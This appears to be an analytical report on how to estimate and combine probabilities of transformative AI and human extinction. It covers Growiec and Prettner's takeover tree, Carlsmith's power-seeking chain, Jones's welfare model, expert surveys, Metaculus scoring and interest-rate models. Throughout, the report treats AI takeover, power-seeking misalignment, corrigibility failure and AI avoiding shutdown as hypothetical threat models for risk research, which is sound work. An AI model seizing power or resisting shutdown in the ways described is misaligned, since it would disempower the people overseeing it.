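| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
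| Doom | 18.75% | 19.5% | 15.2% |
| No transformative AI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformative AI without takeover | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| Cornucopia | 6.25% | 10.5% | 64.8% |

Cornucopia is about ten times as likely in the Musk row as in the Bengio row, while doom is slightly less likely. This makes a large difference to expected growth. Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover and consider 20–30% plausible after one. With continuous compounding, as in their model, ten years of growth would make people about 19% richer at 1.75% and about twenty times as rich at 30%.

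The timing of extinction also differs between the rows. AI that was aligned at first accounts for more than half of the extinction risk in the Amodei row but only a third in the Bengio row. When AI is aligned at first, people might have decades of rapid growth before extinction.

To compare these futures, Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. This depends mainly on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Welfare can rise without limit if risk aversion is 1, but it has a ceiling at higher values, so even vast wealth can't make up for much risk. With risk aversion of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its results table and discussion support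 0.28%.) With risk aversion of 1, the limit is 45%.

These limits apply to the risk given a takeover, so comparing them with an overall p(doom) can be badly misleading. In the row for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, p₁ is 0.5 and the other three values are 0.01, which gives a p(doom) of 0.01%. This is far below the 0.28% limit, but mostly because takeover is so unlikely. If a takeover did happen, the chance of immediate doom would be 1%, more than three times the limit.

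A low chance of takeover doesn't change the planner's answer either, at least in this calculation. Transformative AI without a takeover brings the same 1.75% growth as no transformative AI, so a smaller p₂ reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Growiec and Prettner expect somewhat faster growth if transformative AI arrives without a takeover. Counting this extra growth could reverse the planner's decision.

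### What the tree leaves out

The tree assumes that AI causes doom only through a takeover. This excludes accidents and deliberate misuse, including the stories by Critch and Tsimerman in which people use AI to kill. If 4% of the futures in the Bengio row with transformative AI but no takeover ended in such a disaster, the probability of doom would rise by one percentage point to 19.75%. The probability of arrival or doom would stay at 50%, because these disasters would also happen after transformative AI arrives. Only a disaster caused by weaker AI could raise that probability.

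Doom in the tree includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the overlap between T and X is smaller than p(doom). Redwood Research's rough guess is that a quarter of AI takeovers would result in extinction. If the same fraction applied to doom in the Bengio row, the overlap would be 4.7%, not 18.75%.

However, the tree's definition of doom is too narrow for a forecaster who worries about any permanent loss of control, because it leaves out cornucopia, where AI has also taken over permanently. If doom meant any irreversible takeover, its probability would be p₁p₂, rising from 18.75% to 25% in the Bengio row and from 15.2% to 80% in the Musk row.

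Transformative AI must arrive within the chosen period, but doom can come after the period ends. In one example, Growiec and Prettner place the doom from a failure of corrigibility 50 years after takeover, which could easily be too late to count in a forecast for 2100. Removing all the delayed doom from the Bengio row would cut p(doom) to 12.5%.

Even with 0.5 at every fork, the result depends on how many forks there are and where they are placed. Once AI has taken over, people avoid doom only if two forks both go well, so the risk is 75%. Adding a third fork that must also go well would raise the row's overall p(doom) from 18.75% to 21.9%. Adding a fork before takeover instead, such as whether AI can gain control of enough robots and factories, would halve the 18.75% to 9.4%.

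### A branch for extinction without transformative AI

In its main form the tree has no extinction from other causes, so the chance of arrival or doom always equals p₁. Adding a branch corrects this. If q is the chance of extinction when transformative AI does not arrive, the new outcome has probability (1 − p₁)q, and the chance of at least one outcome becomes:

p₁ + (1 − p₁)q

Suppose q is 2%, roughly the risk by 2100 that Metaculus users attribute to causes other than AI. For simplicity, suppose also that these causes are just as dangerous in futures with transformative AI but no AI doom. The Bengio row then changes as follows.

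| Outcome | Original tree | With other extinction risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI doom | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| Transformative AI, then extinction from another cause | 0% | 0.625% |
| Transformative AI without doom or extinction | 31.25% | 30.625% |
| Extinction without transformative AI | 0% | 1% |
| Neither | 50% | 49% |

The chance of transformative AI, doom or extinction rises from 50% to 51%. Doom and extinction now total 20.4%, so adding that to the 50% chance of transformative AI would give 70.4%, which is still 19.4 points too high.

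The new branch matters most to people who think AI is safe. In the LeCun row it adds almost the same one percentage point, which is about a hundred times that row's risk of AI doom. It adds nothing in the Amodei and Musk rows, because transformative AI is certain in those rows.

Growiec and Prettner consider other dangers in an extension to their welfare calculations. A constant hazard m from these dangers has the same effect as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + m, provided that developing AI doesn't change m. They note that AI might lower m by designing vaccines or raise it by designing pathogens. But these calculations start at the moment of takeover, so the extension can't be used to estimate the probability that people die out before transformative AI arrives.

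### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had already broken down the risk in a similar way. He considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or political strategy, and that can plan and understand what power would let them do. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

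| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
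| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six steps | about 5% |

The catastrophe can again happen only if the first step does, so the chance of at least one is 65%, not the 70% that adding 65% and 5% would give. The first step differs slightly from T because it only requires that people could build these systems. People might also survive the loss of power that the 5% describes, so it isn't a probability of extinction.

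Growiec and Prettner's tree puts takeover before misalignment, so it includes cases where people give up control to an AI that turns out to be aligned. Carlsmith puts misalignment first and counts only power that AI gains against people's intentions, so his 40% for the loss of power can't be used as p₂.

Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had always called the result of his six steps a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without every step being true. Using low and high values for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%. When he left Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic in late 2025, he described himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* as "substantially more worried" about misalignment than was typical at the company.

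He also warned that long chains can produce low estimates simply because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps and again got about 5%, but he had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so this is weak evidence against the bias. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that people may underestimate the risk when they think about avoiding a catastrophe rather than about reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The last two forks of Growiec and Prettner's tree are closer to the second approach, because people survive a takeover only if the AI passes both tests.

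Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet asked experts for the four probabilities. The nearest substitute may be the reviews of Carlsmith's report, in which other researchers gave their own probabilities for his steps. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, some answers are missing because reviewers were reluctant to accept how he divided up the problem. Experts with similar reservations might also object to the four forks.

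### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, reduced the choice to a single gamble. Society decides once whether to adopt advanced AI. If it does, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. Adoption is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × (welfare with AI) > (welfare without AI)

The highest acceptable risk is therefore one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. The table shows this limit for three levels of risk aversion. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

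| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the limit, but longer lives raise it a great deal. Jones explains that extra wealth soon loses its value, whereas a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of dying in the gamble. He also notes that, in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree and might want lower limits.

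All these limits are far above the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner get with risk aversion of only 1.5. Most of the gap comes from how Growiec and Prettner value life. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on American estimates. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence level at which life has no value. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which makes a year of life worth roughly 430 times a year's consumption. With Jones's factor of six and their other assumptions unchanged, the 0.28% limit would rise to about 16%. The LeCun row's 1% risk of immediate doom after a takeover would then be acceptable.

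As in the tree, extinction in this model can only follow the adoption of AI. If society had a 60% chance of adopting AI and δ were 4%, the probability of both adoption and extinction would be 2.4%, and the probability of either would be 60%. Jones also thinks the possibilities are correlated, because existential risk seems most likely in the futures where AI could raise living standards the most.

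Under his rule, the danger of AI also affects whether people adopt it. With risk aversion of 2 and no change in the death rate, a society that followed the rule would adopt AI at a δ of 4% but refuse it at 6%. Beyond the limit, the overlap would therefore fall to zero because society would refuse the technology. Growiec and Prettner doubt that societies will decide this way. They expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide for everyone, and think these people may be unusually willing to gamble or feel that competition leaves them no choice.

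## What surveys and forecasting platforms ask, and how to combine their answers

A forecaster needs P(T), P(X | T) and P(X | no T) to fill in the four cells, but surveys seldom ask the same people for all three. Most ask separately when AI will reach a certain level of ability and how likely some catastrophe is, and the two questions often cover different time periods.

### Surveys from 2026

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

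This is a marginal probability, because it covers every cause and doesn't assume that AGI arrives. But it isn't a probability of extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans in their present form were gone. Depending on how that respondent defines extinction, their answer may leave out some futures in which X is true.

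The median respondent also gave a 50% chance that AGI would exist by 2033. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted it. The 50% is for 2033 and the 25% is for 2100, so they can't be combined directly. Both figures also come from an unusual group, since people who think AGI is distant or harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety.

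The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range questions), draws on a wider range of opinion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

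The question's wording affects how much the two outcomes overlap. A panelist might be certain that AGI will exist by 2100 but doubt that most colleagues will agree. And if an AI killed everyone before the panel could vote, there would be no majority to record, so the question leaves out some futures in which both outcomes happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally made a related mistake by treating a forecast of the panel's opinion as the probability of the event itself. The institute revised the report after critics pointed this out.

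Another question in the same survey comes closer to this report's meaning of T. Panelists divided 100% among levels of impact that AI might have reached by 2040. On average, experts gave 24% to an impact like that of agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans. The levels are mutually exclusive, so these add up to a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture. For superforecasters the total was 31.5%. Both totals are marginal probabilities, and they count only change that has happened by 2040.

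The 10% chance, under rapid AI progress, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 comes from the panel's next survey. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some panelists doubted that anyone could separate the causes, because they expected AI to play a part in every route to catastrophe. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, had a similar difficulty. One of its risk categories overlapped with its AI category, and the forecasters weren't sure where wars caused by AI belonged, so adding the categories could count the same war twice.

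Later in 2026, several AI researchers gave estimates of extinction risk that look comparable but aren't. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50%, with no horizon.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

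Only Hubinger gives a marginal probability with a date. Williams's 70% is conditional on there being no regulation or slowdown, so the marginal probability could be much lower. For example, someone who accepted the 70% but thought regulation or a slowdown was 85% likely, and expected either to remove the danger, would have a marginal probability of 10.5% (0.15 × 0.70).

Surveys of attitudes can't replace these probabilities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favor slowing or stopping frontier development, but a researcher could hold that view whether they put the probability of extinction at 2% or 60%.

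### Metaculus and the problem of scoring extinction

The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers extinction alone. In November 2025, the forecast was 1.8%, based on 142 forecasters. This probability is conditional on AGI and covers only the five years after AGI arrives. If AGI came in 2040, the question would cover extinction by 2045 and leave out the 55 years from then to 2100. The forecast therefore can't be used as P(X | T) for 2100 without an allowance for extinction more than five years after AGI.

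Forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave a 1% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. If AI would cause nearly all such extinctions, the chance that it causes extinction by 2100 must be at least 1.8% times the chance that AGI arrives by 2095. That product stays within 1% only if the chance of AGI by 2095 is no higher than 56%. Different people may have answered the two questions, so perhaps nobody held both views, but anyone who thinks AGI is very likely this century can't consistently adopt both numbers. Growiec and Prettner's March 2026 reading of Metaculus, about 3 percentage points of risk from AI by 2100, differs from both.

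Forecasting platforms also give forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to lose points if it happened. Under one common rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that extinction has a 20% chance, and reports 20%, gets a penalty of 0.04 if humanity survives, whereas a forecast of 0% would get no penalty.

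| Forecast | Penalty if people survive | Penalty if people die out | Expected penalty | Expected penalty that anyone can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The forecaster does better by answering 0% than by answering honestly, but only because the platform can't collect penalties after extinction. Someone who believes the probability is q and forecasts p has an expected collectable penalty of (1 − q) × p², which is lowest when p is zero, whatever q is. Many forecasters presumably answer honestly anyway, so the size of the effect on the 1.8% is unknown, but the incentive can only lower that figure.

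The incentive can distort forecasts of transformative AI too. If a platform waited until 2100 to score T, it would score forecasts only in futures where people survived, so the best answer would be the probability of T given survival. For the forecaster who gives 60% to T, 15% to X and 12% to both, that is 48/85, or 56%. Scoring the question as soon as T happens mostly avoids this, as long as people survive long enough to score it.

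### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around the scoring problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. For dates after 2030, participants also predicted one another's forecasts and earned rewards for accuracy. The organizers could calculate these scores within months because they didn't depend on the eventual outcomes.

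The method rewards people for knowing what others think, which may not be the same as knowing the future. Participants with better scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they were a fairly small community whose members had often discussed forecasts.

The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

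| By | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

These are marginal probabilities, so a forecaster could give a low number because they thought AI was harmless or because they thought powerful AI was far off. Both views were common among the superforecasters. Many argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places. One participant recalled that many also suspected recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier waves that ended in disappointment.

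A survey after the tournament helps separate the two explanations, because it asked for the chance of extinction assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. It also asked about transformative AI by 2070, using a definition that required world output to rise by more than 15% in a year. The first row of the table covers only the people who answered this survey, so its figures differ from the tournament's.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
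|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' probability of extinction more than quadruples under either condition, so they did not treat AI and extinction as competing outcomes. Extending the horizon to 2200 triples the conditional probability, which suggests they expected most of the extinction risk to come more than thirty years after AGI. For the experts, the later horizon adds only one or two percentage points.

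### Checking conditional forecasts against timelines

A forecaster can use these conditional figures to check a timeline. Let A stand for AGI by 2070 and X for extinction by 2100. Their overlap, P(A) × P(X | A), can't exceed P(X). Dividing both sides by P(X | A) gives:

P(A) ≤ P(X) / P(X | A)

If extinction is four times as likely with AGI by 2070 as it is overall, the chance of AGI by 2070 can be at most one in four. With the superforecasters' exact figures, the limit is 0.225/1, or 22.5%. The chance could reach that limit only if there were no risk of human extinction by 2100 without AGI by 2070. If half the risk came from futures without it, the chance of AGI by 2070 would be about 11%. For the experts, the limit is 33% for AGI and 67% for transformative AI.

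Superforecasters have given much higher probabilities elsewhere. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. The skeptics' median was a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. A forecaster who gave that 90% and also kept to the 22.5% limit would have to put at least 67.5 percentage points between 2070 and 2100. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave an 80% chance of agreement on AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a median year of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047.

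The comparison doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. The groups had different members and answered in different years. The 2022 definition of AGI also required AI to replace human labor completely or to transform the world as profoundly, while the later definitions covered only cognitive or non-physical work. Someone who expected robots to lag far behind software could give the 2022 event a much lower probability.

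The 2022 questions also differed in scope, since the unconditional one covered extinction caused by AI, while the conditional ones covered human extinction without specifying a cause. A strict check would need the superforecasters' probability of extinction from all causes. If that were 0.5%, for example, the limit on AGI by 2070 would rise from 22.5% to 50%.

A group's median answers can fail the check even when each member's answers pass it. In this invented example, three people each think extinction is possible only if AGI arrives by 2070.

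| | P(A) | P(X given A) | P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Ben | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Carla | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

Each person's three numbers are coherent because the third is the product of the first two. The medians aren't coherent, because they would limit the chance of AGI to 0.1/1, or 10%, when the median is 50%. This happens because each median can come from a different person, here Carla for the first column and Ben for the other two. A failed check on medians therefore shows that they can't describe a single forecaster. To find out whether the tournament's participants contradicted themselves, someone would have to apply the check to each person's answers.

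Some individuals probably did contradict themselves. One participant remembered colleagues who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Because of that assumption, these are net probabilities, and the actual chance of the technology arriving by those dates is somewhat lower.

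The survey's question about when machines could do every occupation left out this instruction. The 50% date moved to 2116, and the 10% date was 2037. Grace and colleagues mention that respondents may have expected a major disruption to science, but they also suggest other explanations. For example, these respondents first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines. So for almost the same T, a forecaster could take a probability of 50% by 2047 from one question and between 10% and 50% by that year from the other.

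Respondents assumed that machines able to do every task would exist at some point, then divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the latter. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. The probabilities add up to 100% because they all assume that the technology arrives, so the 5% is conditional on its arrival. It also has no time limit, because the question was about the long run. Multiplying 50% by 5% gives a 2.5% chance that, assuming no disruption, the technology arrives by 2047 and eventually leads to something extremely bad. The probability that both happen by 2047 is a different quantity, because the bad outcome could come later.

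Separate groups of respondents also gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. This time the survey did not tell them to assume that the technology exists. Each group saw one of three wordings.

| Cause and horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no horizon | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
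| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no horizon | 10% | 19.4% |

A disaster from losing control of AI is one kind of disaster from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than a disaster from AI advances in general. But the median estimate for it was twice as high. No respondent saw two wordings, so none contradicted themselves, but the result shows how much wording can change the median. Adding a 100-year horizon hardly changed the answers, either because respondents expected most of the danger within a century or because they paid little attention to the date.

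*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported asking 241 language models the version of the question about future AI advances with no time horizon. Their answer of about 10% falls between the researchers' median and mean. Language models learn from text that includes many of the same human estimates, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round of the human survey in 2024, whose results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

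### Filling the table from one study

The table compares the main estimates of catastrophe. Where a source has two groups, the lower figure belongs to the superforecasters or skeptics.

| Source | Estimate | Kind of probability | Horizon | Extinction alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit survey, 2026 | 25% | Marginal, any cause | 2100 | No, includes disempowerment |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | 10% | Conditional on rapid AI progress | 2100 | No, deaths of over 10% of people |
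| Metaculus, 2025 | 1.8% | Conditional on AGI | Five years after AGI | Yes |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | 0.12% and 20% | Marginal, AI-caused | 2100 | No, includes permanent collapse |
| Grace and colleagues, outcome question | 5% | Conditional on machines that can do every task | None | No, any extremely bad outcome |
| Grace and colleagues, direct questions | 5% or 10% | Marginal, AI-caused | None, or 100 years | No, includes disempowerment |
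| Tournament, 2022 | 0.38% and 3% | Marginal, AI-caused | 2100 | Yes, or fewer than 5,000 survivors |
| Survey after the tournament | 1% and 6% | Conditional on AGI by 2070 | 2100 | Yes |

None of these questions is directly about the joint probability of T and X. The estimates for AI-caused catastrophe come closest, because an AI able to cause one would usually count as transformative under a capability test.

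Rosenberg and colleagues' study is the easiest to turn into a four-cell table, since the same people forecast powerful AI and AI-caused catastrophe for the same date. The concerned group gave medians of 88% for powerful AI and 20% for catastrophe, and the skeptics gave 90% and 0.12%. Filling in the cells still takes four assumptions:

1. A group's two medians can stand for one person's views.
2. "Powerful AI", which covers cognitive work only, can stand for T.
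3. An AI-caused existential catastrophe can stand for X. The study counts extinction, and also a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.
4. Every such catastrophe comes after powerful AI arrives.

| Cell | Concerned | Skeptics | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 0.12% | The whole catastrophe figure, by assumption 4 |
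| Powerful AI without AI catastrophe | 68% | 89.88% | Powerful AI minus "both" |
| AI catastrophe without powerful AI | 0% | 0% | Assumption 4 |
| Neither | 12% | 10% | The remainder |

The concerned group's forecasts give an 88% chance of at least one outcome and the skeptics' give 90%, although the concerned group's chance of catastrophe is more than 160 times as high. Given powerful AI, the concerned group puts the chance of catastrophe at about 23% and the skeptics put it at 0.13%.

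The concerned group's two figures add up to 108%, so the outcomes must overlap by at least 8 points, whether or not assumption 4 holds. If weaker AI caused 5 of the 20 points of risk, the combined probability would rise from 88% to 93%. The skeptics' figures add up to 90.12%, so the outcomes could in principle be mutually exclusive, but treating them that way would change the combined probability by only 0.12 points.

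Assumption 3 leaves out extinction from other causes. Giving such extinctions a 2% chance if powerful AI doesn't arrive would add only 0.24 percentage points to the concerned group's combined probability, because the group puts the chance of powerful AI not arriving at 12%. Assumption 1 is harder to test without individual answers, and it can fail badly, as it does for the invented group of three.

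The researchers also asked about the next thousand years. Their list of bad outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. They worded the outcomes to be mutually exclusive, so a respondent could add the probabilities together, but any of the outcomes could still occur in a world with powerful AI. The median total was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, much closer than the two groups' forecasts for 2100. The concerned group put most of the probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period.

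A survey could avoid most of these assumptions by asking each person for the chance of T and for the chance of X with and without T. Rosenberg and colleagues have already used this design for nearer events, such as evaluators finding that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. In one of their illustrations, a person gives an event a 20% chance and puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 6.2% if the event happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighting these two figures by the chances that the event does and doesn't happen gives 25%, which matches the person's overall estimate.

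### Why shorter timelines make exclusivity harder to sustain

If T and X are mutually exclusive, P(X) can be at most 1 − P(T), and this limit falls as the horizon moves later. With AGI as T, the 2026 panel's median timeline would limit the probability of extinction to 60% by 2050, 40% by 2065 and 20% by 2100. A forecaster who expected AGI sooner would have to accept a lower limit, however dangerous they thought AGI was.

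All 59 respondents at the Summit on Existential Security put an even chance of AGI at 2045 or earlier, so they all gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2100. Nine of them also gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 70% chance. For each of those nine, the two probabilities add up to at least 120%, so they must overlap by at least 20 points. Some of that overlap may be disempowerment that people survive, but these respondents' answers rule out treating AGI and catastrophe as mutually exclusive. This argument avoids the problem with medians because it uses each person's own answers. Respondents who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher risks, though the correlation between years to AGI and risk was weak (−0.25).

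Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group with short timelines. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If the technology and extinction were mutually exclusive, someone who gave the technology a 95% chance by 2100 could give extinction at most a 5% chance. But if they also thought the technology would have a 10% chance of being followed by extinction by then, the probability of both would already be 9.5%.

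If transformative AI arrives early, there is also more time for extinction to follow before the horizon. Metaculus users forecast when the last human would die if AI caused extinction before 2300. Their median was July 2046, with a range from July 2033 to 2084. By that forecast, an extinction caused by AI would probably happen by 2100.

Earlier arrival of transformative AI also leaves less time for something else to kill everyone first. Suppose other causes have a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the 74 years from the end of 2026. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2080, about 1.5 percentage points of that risk fall before then, compared with only about 0.2 points if it would arrive at the end of 2033.

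*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) reports that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Progress was also quicker than the 2026 panel expected. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

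A short median timeline doesn't make arrival by 2100 certain, though. In January 2026 Kokotajlo still gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2195. A forecaster with a long tail like this needs to estimate the chance of T by 2100 separately, because the median year gives little information about how much probability lies after 2100.

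## When the combined probability is the right input for a decision

Most decisions don't require separate probabilities for all four combinations of transformative AI (T) and human extinction (X) happening or not. If someone would act the same way whether they expected transformative AI with survival or human extinction, they only need the probability that at least one of T and X happens. This is usually true of long-term saving. If they would act differently, as is often the case when choosing between charities, they most need to know how that probability is divided between the two outcomes.

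### Why expected riches and expected extinction both discourage saving

In a 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI, long-term real interest rates would be high. (A real interest rate is the rate after subtracting inflation.) Their starting point is the Ramsey rule, a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, a rate that includes the chance that they won't be alive to see it. The parameter σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mix of lean and rich years.

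The risk of extinction affects ρ. In the post's example, someone sees a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year, and otherwise expects the same income as this year. If they borrow $10 at 0% interest, they expect to repay only $5, so they should borrow as much as they can. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the interest rate reaches 100%.

The prospect of riches raises interest rates through g, the growth rate. People who expect to be far wealthier in ten years have little reason to go without now, so they save less and borrow more. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, certain growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%. Whether people expect extinction or riches, fewer of them want to lend, and interest rates rise until enough people are willing to.

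### A model with a 30-year horizon

Nobody is certain when transformative AI will arrive or what will follow, so Chow and colleagues built a model with probabilities for both. It has these inputs:

- The yearly chance that transformative AI arrives is 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. These figures smooth a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra.
- When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year.
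- Until then, growth is 1.8% a year.
- ρ is 1% and σ is 1.

With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's timeline, the 30-year rate is 5.9%.

The split between extinction and growth has little effect on this result. The rate is 5.8% if transformative AI never causes extinction and 6.3% if it always does, because a 30-year bond is worth buying only for the futures in which an extra dollar will still be useful. The table shows how the model's futures divide after 30 years. The last column compares the value of an extra dollar in each with its value in a future without transformative AI.

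| After 30 years | Probability | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome has happened | 37% | 100% |
| Transformative AI with survival | 54% | Roughly 10% on average, and under 1% if AI arrived 20 years earlier |
| Extinction | 9% | 0% |

An extra dollar is worth little in the second row and nothing in the third, so moving probability from the second row to the third matters much less than moving it out of the first. If every arrival of transformative AI meant extinction, the bond would be useful only in the 37% of futures with neither outcome. Lenders would want about 3.4% a year extra to make up for the other 63%, which compounds with the original 2.8% to give 6.3%.

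The yearly chance of arrival already includes AI-caused extinction, so a forecaster shouldn't add it again. Someone who treated it as a separate danger might add 0.3% to 0.6% a year (15% of the arrival hazard) to ρ, which would raise the 30-year rate from 5.9% to about 6.4%. This error is as large as the effect of moving the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100%. The model leaves out extinction from other causes, so a forecaster who thinks an asteroid or a pandemic might kill everyone first is right to add that hazard to ρ.

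Chow and colleagues' later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines aligned transformative AI as technology that raises world growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. The two cases are mutually exclusive, but the model's probability of arrival includes both.

### When the split affects interest rates

The combined probability works here because an extra dollar is worth very little to people who are very rich. Chow and colleagues describe two exceptions. AI might keep inventing new goods that people badly want, so that an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become. Or people might care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, in which case growth that made everybody richer would not reduce the value of an extra dollar.

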